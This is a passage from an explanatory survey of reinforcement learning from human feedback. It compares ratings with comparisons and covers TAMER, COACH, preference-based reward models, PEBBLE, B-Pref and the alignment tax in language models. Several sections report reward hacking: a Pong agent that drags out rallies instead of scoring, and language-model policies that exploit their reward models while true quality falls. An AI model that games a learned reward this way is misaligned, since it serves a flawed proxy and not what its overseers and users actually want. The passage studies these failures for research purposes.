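This test held human time constant, so the number of labels differed. People gave about 14.0 ratings per minute but 8.7 comparisons, or roughly 420 against 260 in half an hour. Comparing was slowest in Cheetah, where the two clips often looked alike. Comparing was faster in Shah and colleagues' tasks, but people in those tasks mostly judged words and pictures and didn't have to watch two videos. Ratings may therefore have done better because there were more of them, not because each one was better training data. Participants found comparing more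 demanding and discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally.

More rating levels help up to a point. In another Cheetah test, where one of the researchers gave the ratings, agents did better with three to seven levels than with two or eight. White and colleagues think people find it hard to use many levels consistently.

### What comparisons leave out

A person who prefers one clip to another can't use a comparison to say that both are bad. White and colleagues point out that an algorithm that learns only from comparisons therefore can't measure how far its agent still is from what the person wants. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of r̂, which matters most in tasks that can end early.

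Comparisons also don't record how much better the winner is. Suppose one policy beats another by 1 point in six situations out of ten and loses by 10 points in the other four. It wins most of the comparisons but is 34 points worse in total. Because human choices are noisy, how often a clip wins gives some information about the size of the gap. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a clip that wins 73 per cent of the time is ahead by 1, and one that wins 95 per cent of the time is ahead by about 3. But measuring these frequencies takes many judgements, and large gaps are hard to tell apart because the better clip nearly always wins.

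One solution is to ask people how much better one option is than the other. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people moved a slider between two robot trajectories to show how strongly they preferred one. Reward functions learned from the slider positions predicted people's later answers better than those learned from plain choices. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports a similar benefit for language models, with people preferring models trained on feedback about the strength of preferences.

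Scoring can also include comparison, which helps keep the scores consistent. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), the person sees four earlier trajectories and their scores while scoring each new one, and can revise the earlier scores. In a small test with real users, about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated robot arm to press a button.

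Ratings also lose information, because two clips both rated good look equal to the program even if one is clearly better. White and colleagues suggest using ratings first, to learn roughly what is good, and comparisons later to refine the result. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) combines the two for language models. It collected preferences for responses that already had ratings, to compare Bradley–Terry and regression models on matched data, and then trained a reward model with a combination of the two methods. This model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and ranked first among more than 140 models in October 2024.

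## How each method loses learned behaviour

An agent can lose correctly learned behaviour in three ways. *Unlearning* results from how the algorithm interprets a score, and it can happen even in a program that stores a separate number for every action in every state. *Catastrophic forgetting* results from the neural network, where the same weights affect the output in many states, and it can happen even if the trainer's scores are perfectly consistent. Preference-based methods can also fail because the reward model is outdated. The model may fit every label it has, but if the agent now behaves in ways that no label covers, maximising the predicted reward can make its behaviour worse.

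### Praise that makes a robot drive off

MacGlashan and colleagues built a scenario where TAMER consistently unlearns. They wanted the TurtleBot to stay still whenever it could see the ball, and to drive forward if it could see only the cylinder. They first showed it the ball alone and rewarded it for staying with many rapid presses of the button. They then showed it the cylinder alone and taught it to drive forward. When they put out both objects, the robot correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

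Some made-up numbers show how this happens. Suppose that, with both objects in view, Ĥ predicts a score of 5 for staying and 2 for driving forward. Staying has the higher prediction because this version of TAMER adds up rapid presses into one large label. The single press then produces a label of only 1. With a learning rate of 0.8, TAMER moves its prediction for staying most of the way towards the new label:

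Ĥ ← 5 + 0.8 × (1 − 5) = 1.8

TAMER still predicts 2 for driving forward, so that is now the best-rated action. The trainer meant "yes, keep doing that", but TAMER treated the press as evidence that staying deserves a 1 rather than a 5.

A lower learning rate only delays the problem. At 0.1, the first press lowers the prediction from 5 to 4.6, and the fourteenth takes it below 2.

This kind of unlearning can happen only when approving scores vary in size. If every approval produced a label of 1, no prediction would rise above 1, so further approval couldn't lower it. Deep TAMER with +1 and −1 buttons avoids this case because it stores ten quick presses of +1 as ten labels of 1. But a trainer who can vary the size of the scores, and who praises an action less as the agent adopts it, will produce the falling labels that cause this unlearning.

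### Why praise can't do this in COACH

In COACH, a score sets the direction and size of a change to the policy, rather than being a target for a prediction. Any positive score, however small, therefore makes the action more probable. If the 5 and 2 are now action preferences in a COACH policy, the robot stays with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.953. After a single +1 with a learning rate of 0.8, the probability rises to 0.956. The TurtleBot version, which changes the preferences directly, would raise the preference for staying to 5.8 and the probability to 0.978.

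In COACH, praise protects only the action that receives it, in the state where the agent took it, and only if the update step is small enough for the gradient to predict its effect well. If the trainer presses the button late, COACH may strengthen the wrong action. Strengthening an action in one state can also strengthen it in similar states where it is wrong. A negative score reliably makes an action less likely, even if the action was correct and the trainer was only criticising it for being slightly clumsy.

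### Forgetting the ball while learning the cylinder

TAMER also lost learned behaviour during ordinary training. MacGlashan and colleagues report that this happened with all five of the TurtleBot's behaviours, including the three it learned successfully. After teaching the robot a new decision, the trainer had to repeat feedback about earlier ones. In the task of alternating between the ball and the cylinder, the robot lost so much of what it had learned about the ball that TAMER failed.

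They believe the cause is the same as in the constructed scenario, where a new score in a similar situation changes the target. Both algorithms used the same features and kind of linear function, so a larger model doesn't explain COACH's success.

The experiment shows that TAMER lost the behaviour with this trainer, but it doesn't establish why. The ball and the cylinder had separate colour features. When only the cylinder was in view, the ball's features should have been near zero, so training could hardly change their weights. It could still change one extra parameter for each action, which applies in every state. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore have been interference. With both objects in view, the new weights for the cylinder also contributed to the predictions and may have outweighed those for the ball. The trainer also reduced praise over time, which suited COACH better.

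### Whether replaying old feedback helps

The TurtleBot's version of TAMER used each score once. Deep TAMER keeps every score in its replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly, so a new score can't simply overwrite an old one. If the buffer held one label of 5 and one label of 1 for staying, the best prediction would be their average, 3, and the robot would still stay. After four single presses, each adding a label of 1, the average would fall to (5 + 4) / 5 = 1.8 and the robot would drive off, so replay would only have delayed the mistake from the first press to the fourth.

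Averaging is sensible if the scores are noisy measurements of a fixed opinion. Warnell and colleagues assume this when they model the trainer as following one hidden function H(s,a) throughout. If the trainer's standards change, the average combines current judgements with outdated ones. If a trainer gives a detour +1 twelve times while the agent is a beginner and then starts giving it −1, the average doesn't fall below zero until the thirteenth criticism. An agent that used each score once, with a learning rate of 0.2, would go from a prediction of 1 to one below zero after four criticisms. Replay therefore helps an agent keep good behaviour, but makes it harder for the trainer to remove behaviour that is no longer good enough.

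A replay buffer also preserves mistakes. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) found that robots learned manipulation tasks poorly from good-or-bad feedback alone, and suggests that slightly mistimed feedback put undesirable actions into the buffer, where the program could train on them repeatedly.

One solution is to discard old feedback. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2025) explains why methods that learn from directional corrections, such as D-COACH, often keep only recent corrections. In the earlier steering example, a signal to go left turned a setting of 0.2 into a stored target of 0.1. If the policy later improves to −0.1, which is further left, that target pulls the car back to the right. The paper's method instead stores the correction as a set of acceptable actions, roughly "anything to the left of 0.2". That set includes −0.1, so the old correction remains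 valid.

A score alone has no direction, so this solution doesn't directly apply to TAMER. Pref-GUIDE compares scores only with others from the same few seconds, which is closer to what TAMER would need. The program can then keep old feedback without assuming that the trainer's standards stayed the same.

### Lapses and permanent forgetting in Minecraft

Catastrophic forgetting is a separate problem that can occur even when the meaning of the trainer's feedback stays the same. Updating a network's weights to improve its behaviour in one corner of a room can also change its behaviour in another. Arumugam and colleagues froze Deep COACH's encoder partly for this reason, so that human feedback couldn't damage the image features. The small network on top of the encoder could still forget.

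In the task of walking round the edge of a room, the Deep COACH agent sometimes cut into or through the middle towards the end of training. Arumugam and colleagues attribute these lapses to a few updates from the replay buffer. In almost every case, the agent returned to the correct behaviour after a few more updates. The trainers gave somewhat more feedback during this period to correct the lapses, and then almost none. In some trials, the Deep TAMER agent forgot the behaviour and never recovered it.

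The paper doesn't test why the two methods differed, but differences in their settings may explain it. Deep COACH trained on its buffer at every step, which at four actions per second gave the agent a chance to recover every quarter of a second. Deep TAMER did so only every tenth step, so its agent waited two and a half seconds unless the trainer gave a new score sooner. Deep COACH's entropy bonus also keeps the action probabilities close together, so a few updates can easily disrupt or restore its behaviour. The two methods also used different optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes.

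Deep TAMER permanently forgot learned behaviour even though its buffer had no size limit and still held all the earlier scores. Training on those scores again did not bring the behaviour back.

### Looping between opposite turns

Overlapping scores could make the Deep TAMER agents alternate between left and right turns. In this experiment, each score applied to the roughly seven steps the agent had taken between 0.2 and 2 seconds earlier. Suppose the agent turns left for three steps and then right for three, and the trainer presses −1 because the right turns were wrong. Deep TAMER gives the left turns a target of −1 too. If the trainer praises a left turn half a second later, that score also covers some of the right turns.

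Arumugam and colleagues attribute the looping to these overlaps. The overlaps probably make the predictions for the two turns similar, so a small update or small differences between images can change which is higher. Turning left and then right also returns the agent to its original view, where it is likely to make the same choice again. Deep COACH is less vulnerable because its eligibility trace puts most of the weight on the last step.

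### COACH locked into one action

In Minecraft, the original COACH, with its linear policy, sometimes got stuck on a single action, even with a small learning rate.

In the earlier example of an action with a probability of 0.999, the first criticism hardly reduced the gap of 6.9 between the two preferences. Each criticism has a larger effect as the gap shrinks, but with a learning rate of 0.5, the two actions would become equally likely only after about 1,000 criticisms. The trainer can't speed this up by praising the alternative, because the agent almost never takes it.

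The TurtleBot version of COACH should be less prone to this. It changes the preferences directly, so each criticism would reduce the gap by the full 0.5, and 14 criticisms would be enough.

### How strong the Minecraft evidence is

The evidence for all these failures is thin, since it comes from the same few trials, in which authors trained the agents. Arumugam and colleagues describe the forgetting and looping but don't say how many runs had each problem. They discuss permanent forgetting under the patrol task, which had only three trials, so it presumably affected at most three. They also tuned the settings informally and gave Deep TAMER the same learning rate as their own method.

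The results therefore show that these failures can happen, but not how often, or whether Deep TAMER would forget as badly with settings that suited it better. The trainers also knew how Deep COACH worked, and someone without that knowledge might not have corrected its lapses so effectively.

### Endless rallies in Pong

Preference-based methods have some protection against unlearning. A comparison between two recorded clips doesn't depend on how good the agent has since become, so it can stay valid while the policy improves. Christiano and colleagues could therefore keep refitting r̂ to the labels they had collected. They used all the labels in the robot tasks but only the latest 3,000 in the Atari games, so an Atari run with 5,500 labels had dropped the first 2,500 by the end. Without those early labels, r̂ could lose what it had learned about the mistakes in a beginner's play.

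An untrained r̂ can also do lasting harm, because the agent may irreversibly learn a bad policy from meaningless rewards. To reduce this risk in the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained r̂ for 200 passes through the first labels before the agent started learning.

Old labels can be correct but insufficient because they don't cover what the agent does later. To test this, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, resulting in extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

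The reward model had learned only part of the game's reward. An untrained player often misses the ball and rarely scores, so early clips probably contain many examples of losing a point and few of winning one. An agent can earn high reward from such a model by never missing. If people had continued to label clips, they could have compared an endless rally with a winning shot and corrected the model.

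The Pong test used synthetic labels that matched the game's reward exactly, so human error can't explain the result, which is an average of three runs. The strange rallies appeared only sometimes.

### When the policy exploits the reward model

A reward model can give high scores to behaviour that people would dislike. Reinforcement learning searches for high predicted reward, so it tends to find these errors. The policy may improve at first and then get worse while its predicted reward continues to rise.

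Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied whether new labels solve this problem for language models. They used a large reward model as a simulated labeller and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences. They ran four rounds of collecting labels, fitting a reward model and training a policy.

They measured how far each policy had moved from the original model by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. This is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

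log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π_ref is the original model. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the original rarely gave.

In the first round, policies with a KL divergence above about 200 received negative scores on average from the simulated labeller. After further rounds of labelling, the scores stayed positive even at that divergence. Refitting the reward model to the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels or a sample. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and the policies still exploited the reward model to some extent.

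A better reward model did not always repair a damaged policy. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. They attribute this to low entropy after prolonged training, meaning that the policy gave some responses so much probability that it rarely tried others. The linear COACH agent got stuck on one action in a similar way.

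The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy, and a reward model supplied all the labels. Human labellers make different mistakes from a reward model, so performance may collapse at a different point with human labels.

### Language models that lose skills

Preference training can also damage skills unrelated to the labels, which researchers call the *alignment tax*. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained two models by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on human judgements of which response was more helpful, then tested the models on general knowledge, science questions, programming, mathematics and following instructions.

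| Model | Average of five tests | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.9 → 71.5 | 84.9 → 76.3 | 80.6 → 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 81.5 → 79.2 | 84.1 → 83.9 | 76.4 → 70.4 |

Both models became much worse at following instructions, but only Llama lost much of its mathematical ability. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama on a random 5 per cent of the preference data, its average fell by 2.1 points, compared with 5.4 with the full data. It still improved at distinguishing preferred responses from rejected ones by 3.2 points, almost as much as the 3.8 points it gained with the full data. The most harmful pairs were those in which the original model already strongly favoured one response.

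Losses can be even more uneven across tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on preferences about financial documents. Its accuracy fell by 0.6 points at extracting details from a passage, by 3.5 points at writing structured commands, and by 30 points at sorting questions into five categories. This happened even though the training objective included an extra term that kept the preferred responses probable. Most of the preference pairs favoured long analytical answers, whereas the sorting task required a bare label. That may be why accuracy fell most on that task, but with three tasks and one model, Yuan doesn't claim to have shown the cause.

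Some apparent losses are only changes of format. At one point in Yuan's training runs, average accuracy at extracting details was 62 per cent if the answer had to match exactly, but 99 per cent if "1" counted as equivalent to "Item 1". *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) found that DPO and two related methods lowered scores on multiple-choice questions. It also found that the models sometimes responded to the content of the options instead of choosing one, though they may still have been able to answer correctly.

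Training a model on a new preference objective doesn't always undo what it learned from an earlier one. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models on one preference objective after another and found that the effect on the earlier objective ranged from partial loss to improvement, depending on how the objectives were related and their order.

### Penalising drift from the original model

The usual precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from the original model. In reinforcement learning, the program subtracts a penalty from the reward for each response:

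r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

With β = 0.1, a response that has become three times as probable loses 0.1 × log 3 = 0.11 of its reward. The policy therefore changes only where the gain in predicted reward exceeds the penalty. This limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model and protects skills that the reward doesn't measure. DPO has the same penalty built into its loss. When Kim and colleagues varied β between 0.01 and 0.5, higher values usually preserved more of the models' general skills but reduced what they learned from the preferences.

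The KL penalty has to be large enough to affect training. Wolf and colleagues used β = 0.0001, so a policy at a KL divergence of 200 received an average penalty of only 0.02. Their results show that a penalty this small doesn't prevent exploitation, but they don't show that larger penalties would also fail.

Researchers disagree about how closely drift and forgetting are related. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much a model forgot. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found only a moderate correlation of 0.52. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), greater drift went with more forgetting on one data set but often with less on another, though each correlation came from only six models. Forgetting can also depend on where the policy changes, so a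 policy may lose a skill after a small change yet keep everything important after a large one.

The penalty also can't protect skills that the original model didn't have. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) studied skills that models gained and then lost during the same run of reinforcement learning. In mathematics, where the original model had more left to learn, a KL penalty limited the gains and still allowed more forgetting than replaying the model's own successful solutions. In programming, the original model could already solve nearly all the problems within 64 attempts each. A strong penalty preserved most of that ability but led to much smaller gains than replay.

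Replaying correct solutions to mathematics problems works better than replaying a trainer's scores because a correct solution stays correct as the model improves. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses correctness, by restricting the KL penalty to the distribution of correct responses so that the model can abandon its wrong ones. In its experiments, this balanced learning the new task and keeping old skills better than existing penalties did.

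## What each method costs in labels, human time and agent experience

A method that needs less of one of these three things (labels, human time or agent experience) often needs more of another. The table compares the published figures. Its last row covers PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a later preference-based method designed to need fewer labels.

| Method | Task | Human signals | Human time | Agent steps |
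|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Atari Bowling from screen images (learned nothing useful) | No separate count | 15 minutes | About 18,000 |
| Deep TAMER | Atari Bowling from screen images | 720 to 1,000 scores | 15 minutes | About 18,000 |
| COACH | One behaviour on the TurtleBot | Not reported | Under 2 minutes | Under 3,600 |
| Deep COACH | One Minecraft task | Under 100 scores | 10 to 15 minutes | Hundreds |
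| Preference-based reward model | One simulated robot task | 700 comparisons | 35 to 58 minutes | Millions |
| Preference-based reward model | One Atari game | 5,500 comparisons | About 5 hours | 50 million |
| PEBBLE | A simulated walking robot | 1,400 comparisons, all from a program | None (a person would need 70 to 117 minutes) | About 200,000 by the last label |

Only TAMER and Deep TAMER share a task in the table, so it can't be used to rank all the methods. COACH appears to need the fewest resources, but its robot had only five movements to choose from and relied on hand-designed image features. The Atari agents started from raw pixels and had to learn a whole game.

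### Where the numbers come from

Deep TAMER's agents took about 20 steps per second, so a 15-minute session has 15 × 60 × 20 = 18,000 steps. Warnell and colleagues observed about one score every 25 steps, or 720 scores per session. They also reported a typical total of around 1,000, or one score every 18 steps. Both figures are rough, but they are reasonably close.

The Deep TAMER paper's claim that the agent needs "just a few thousand time steps" is hard to reconcile with the 18,000 steps in the full session. The claim may refer to an earlier point in the session, since the average agent overtook its trainer after 7 minutes, or 8,400 steps.

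MacGlashan and colleagues report only the training time for COACH. At one action every 33 milliseconds, two minutes of training is about 3,600 steps, including those during which the trainer was only checking the result.

Contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer a comparison. At that speed, 700 comparisons take 35 to 58 minutes, and the 5,500 Atari comparisons take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. The paper gives 5 hours as the maximum, so the Atari labellers must have averaged about 3.3 seconds. It gives the minimum as 15 minutes in one place and 30 in another. Fifteen minutes can't be right for 700 comparisons, because it would leave 1.3 seconds for each pair, less than the length of one clip.

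PEBBLE collects labels in batches. With 140 comparisons every 20,000 steps, it uses up 1,400 comparisons in ten batches, or about 200,000 steps. The agent can keep training after that.

### What the table leaves out

Preparation can take as long as training. Deep TAMER's trainers taught for 25 minutes, including their practice session. Each Deep COACH result took about twice the reported time when the warm-up runs are included.

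Deep COACH's count of agent steps is also too low, because it leaves out the 10,000 random-play images used to train its encoder. Those images are more than ten times the experience the agent had with its trainer. Deep TAMER's encoder needed random play too, but Warnell and colleagues don't say how much. PEBBLE also starts with practice without a teacher, but Lee and colleagues include that practice in their learning curves.

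Minutes aren't always comparable either. Arumugam and colleagues slowed Minecraft to a fifth of its normal speed so the trainers had time to react. This is one reason a few hundred steps took them 10 to 15 minutes, while the TurtleBot took thousands of steps in two minutes.

### Whether Deep TAMER reported its sample count

Warnell and colleagues report that Deep TAMER's trainers needed about 1,000 samples in total, but they do so in a parenthesis about the size of the replay buffer, where it is easy to miss. Arumugam and colleagues are therefore only partly right to object that the paper has "no results reporting the total number of samples". The figure doesn't seem to be a later addition, because it also appears in a shorter version of the paper, which has five trainers for the original TAMER instead of nine and doesn't test different delay distributions.

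But 1,000 is a rough total for a whole session. Warnell and colleagues don't report a count for each trainer or how many scores an agent needed to reach a given level of play. Arumugam and colleagues plot the trainers' positive and negative scores over time for both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER.

At the published rates, a trainer would have given an estimated 336 scores (8,400 / 25) by the time the average Deep TAMER agent overtook them. If the session total was 1,000, the estimate rises to about 470 (1,000 × 7 / 15). Both estimates are several times Deep COACH's total of fewer than 100, but the tasks were different (Bowling for Deep TAMER, walking round a room for Deep COACH). Better evidence comes from Minecraft, where both methods had the same trainers and Deep TAMER also needed many more scores than Deep COACH before its behaviour visibly changed.

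### Whether direct updates need less data than preferences

Arumugam and colleagues also suspect that Deep COACH could be more sample-efficient than preference learning, because it doesn't depend on ordinary deep reinforcement learning. They didn't test this, as they ran no experiments on Atari games and didn't try preference learning in Minecraft.

The argument for COACH is mainly that it needs fewer agent steps. This is plausible, because COACH skips the long reinforcement learning run that a preference-based reward model requires. The difference is also very large, with COACH needing hundreds of steps rather than millions. But a Deep COACH agent only had to choose between walking forward and turning left or right in a single small room. Nobody knows how many steps it would need to control a simulated robot with many joints.

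The case is weaker for human labels, because a score and a comparison are not the same unit. One score in Deep COACH applies to at most 10 steps, while a comparison in the robot tasks covers two clips of 15 to 60 steps each. Fewer than 100 scores therefore cover fewer than 1,000 steps, and 700 comparisons cover 21,000 to 84,000. These totals don't measure information, since a comparison doesn't necessarily give much information about each step. Later work also closed the apparent gap in label counts, when PEBBLE taught a robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons.

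### Teaching after the person has left

A live trainer has to watch for as long as the agent practises, which would be about 930 hours for an Atari run. With comparisons, human time depends on the number of questions, so the labellers worked for only about 5 hours. Longer practice still requires some extra labels, but the number of labels grows much more slowly than the number of steps.

COACH learns only while the trainer is giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues consider this infeasible for games that need thousands of hours of practice, and think it would take too much of the trainer's time even for the simplest tasks they studied.

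Deep COACH is a partial exception, because replay keeps updating the policy after the trainer stops giving feedback. However, the replay buffer contains only feedback the trainer has already given, so it provides no feedback on actions in parts of the room where the trainer has given none. A reward model can predict a reward there, though the prediction may be wrong.

Live scores can also train a model that takes over from the person, as in *Pref-GUIDE*. The version that combines everyone's judgements used 50 people scoring for 10 minutes each. That is more than 8 hours of human time for one maze game, and more than an Atari run took with comparisons.

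Live scoring still takes less human time when an agent can learn within minutes. It also suits physical robots, because at the TurtleBot's rate a million steps would take over nine hours of driving.

### The price of an Atari run in 2017

Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of one Atari run. They rented a machine with 16 processors and one graphics card for about $700 a month, and training took about a day, so the computing cost roughly $25. Five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36. At that wage, a live trainer who watched all 930 hours would have cost around $6,700.

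"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concluded that further savings on labels would soon matter little, because computing already cost nearly as much as labour. This was reasonable for the paper's experiments because anyone could judge the tasks in a few seconds, but labels cost far more when the judge has to read two long answers or be an expert. The prices are also nine years old, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

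### PEBBLE: better first questions and reused experience

PEBBLE keeps the Bradley–Terry reward model and changes what happens around it. One change comes before the first question. An untrained agent moves at random, so its clips all look much the same, and a person can learn little from them or say little about them. PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps without any labels, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

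r = log(distance from this state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far)

Suppose k = 1. A state at a distance of 0.1 from the nearest one the agent has visited earns a reward of log 0.1 = −2.3, and a state at a distance of 2 earns log 2 = 0.7. The agent learns to seek states unlike those it has visited, so the teacher's first comparisons are between clips that really differ.

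The other change lets the agent reuse its experience. Christiano and colleagues used *on-policy* algorithms, which learn from fresh experience and then discard it. An *off-policy* algorithm can reuse old steps from a replay buffer, so it needs fewer new ones. But each stored step has a predicted reward, which goes out of date when the reward model changes. If the old model gave a stumble +0.8 and the new one gives it −0.3, the agent would still learn from the stored reward that stumbling is good. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the rewards of all stored steps after every update of the reward model, which takes computation but no human time.

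Lee and colleagues tested the method on three simulated walking and running tasks, using a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. They compared the method with their own version of Christiano and colleagues' method, which used a newer on-policy algorithm.

| Method | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 1,400 | Matched the same off-policy algorithm trained on the true reward |
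| Earlier method, updated | Up to 2,100 | Did not match the same on-policy algorithm trained on the true reward |

On a four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards improved the result a lot, and exploring first improved it further. Exploration also helped the older method on two of the three tasks, so it can be useful without the replay buffer.

These numbers don't carry over to harder tasks. Lee and colleagues used six robot-arm tasks, with budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons for four of them, such as opening a door, and 25,000 or 50,000 for the other two. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours. "Feedback-efficient" here means needing fewer labels than an earlier method on the same task, which can still be a lot.

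Lee and colleagues gave labels themselves to teach behaviours that have no standard reward. A cart learned to swing a pole from 50 comparisons, a four-legged robot learned to wave a leg from 200, and a Hopper robot learned a backflip from 50. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for their backflip, 18 times as many, but both groups judged the result by eye because they had no score for backflips. Lee and colleagues put the human time at no more than an hour. Answering 50 questions would take about 4 minutes at the usual speed, so if the backflip session ran much longer, the person labelling would have spent most of it waiting.

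A walking robot trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg. With another 200 human comparisons, it used both.

### B-Pref: teachers who make mistakes

PEBBLE's main results depend on a teacher that never errs. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark to find out what happens when the teacher is less reliable. Their simulated teacher follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with each clip's true total reward multiplied by a number β. If β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the teacher almost always picks the better clip. They then varied one thing at a time:

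| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses with β = 1, so close pairs are nearly a coin toss |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the clips are about equally good |
| Myopic | Gives less weight to earlier steps, by a factor of 0.9 per step |

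The myopic teacher gives less weight to earlier steps. In a 50-step clip, it counts the reward from a step ten steps before the end at about 35 per cent of its full value, and the reward from the first step at less than 1 per cent.

PEBBLE beat the older method on most tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle and with teachers who skipped questions or called ties, but they often did badly with the stochastic teacher and the one who made mistakes. On the four-legged robot, skipping and calling ties worked better than the oracle's answers. An oracle has to name a winner even when the difference is tiny, which may lead the reward model to exaggerate that difference, and this is a practical reason to give labellers a "tie" button.

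The poor results with wrong answers matter because real people do give wrong answers. Lee and colleagues tried treating each answer as 95 per cent certain instead of 100 per cent, which helped only slightly. They attribute this remedy to Christiano and colleagues, who changed the model's prediction rather than the label. Changing the prediction limits the loss from any answer to 3.0. With a 95 per cent label, the loss has no limit, and is still about 9.5 if the predicted rewards differ by 10 and the teacher picks the wrong clip. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the original adjustment fails.

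B-Pref also tested two design choices in Christiano and colleagues' method. On the four-legged robot, asking about pairs on which the reward models disagreed worked better than asking about random pairs, but the earlier PEBBLE experiments had found no benefit on simpler tasks. Asking more questions early or late made little difference in most tasks compared with asking at a constant rate.

The benchmark used up to 2,000 comparisons for walking and 20,000 for the robot arm. Collecting that many human answers for ten runs with each of six teachers would be impractical, so the teachers are programs. Each program has only one flaw, though, while a tired person might be inattentive, short-sighted and inconsistent at once.

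### Few-label methods in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has concentrated on language models and on choosing questions better. The largest measured reduction in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). Their Gemma language models, trained with fewer than 20,000 labels, matched models trained with 200,000 by the usual *offline* method, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Their method is *online* and updates both the reward model and the language model as choices arrive.

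Its reward model also estimates its own uncertainty, which the program uses to look for informative comparisons. Another change adds a small positive amount to every reinforcement signal. If each comparison of two answers took one minute, avoiding 180,000 of them would save 3,000 hours of human work.

Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to grow, so that a million labels would be as effective as a billion. That 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. They measured a tenfold saving, in a comparison that used one-fiftieth of a million labels.

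Being uncertain about a reward isn't always a good reason to ask about it. If two responses are both terrible, the policy will avoid them whichever is worse. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, therefore direct questions at the differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy. They prove a limit on the total reward the learner loses over T rounds compared with the best policy, which grows as

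T^((β+1)/(β+2))

Here β is a setting that balances seeking reward against staying close to the existing data. With β = 1 the exponent is 2/3, so the average loss per round shrinks as T^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many rounds. The proof covers a simplified problem in which the learner picks from a fixed set of options, so it doesn't directly give the number of labels a real model would need.

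*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses agents that act over many steps. It combines randomised exploration with statistical methods for choosing informative comparisons, and updates only occasionally to reduce the work for people. Its introduction also notes a drawback of offline training, that the labels have to be varied and informative from the start. Christiano and colleagues had the same problem in Pong when they collected all their labels at the beginning.

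### Labels from AI models

An AI model can also replace the person who compares the clips. *Pref-GUIDE* mentions work from 2024 and 2025 in which foundation models (large models trained on broad data) label comparisons for reinforcement learning agents. In language-model training, a language model can already do most of the grading, as with DeepSeek-V4.

Using a model to label reduces human time per label to almost nothing, but someone still has to write the instructions and check the answers, and the model uses computing time. The saving depends on labour's share of the budget. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari estimate, labour was $36 out of $61, so free labels would have cut the total by only 59 per cent, and the agent would still have needed its 50 million steps.

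AI labels can also be consistently wrong, which is more damaging than B-Pref's 10 per cent of random mistakes. If a labeller compares 100 similar pairs and errs at random 10 per cent of the time, about 90 answers are right, and the reward model can still learn which option is better. But a labeller that consistently mistakes length for quality may get all 100 wrong when the worse response is longer, and collecting more of its labels strengthens the error.
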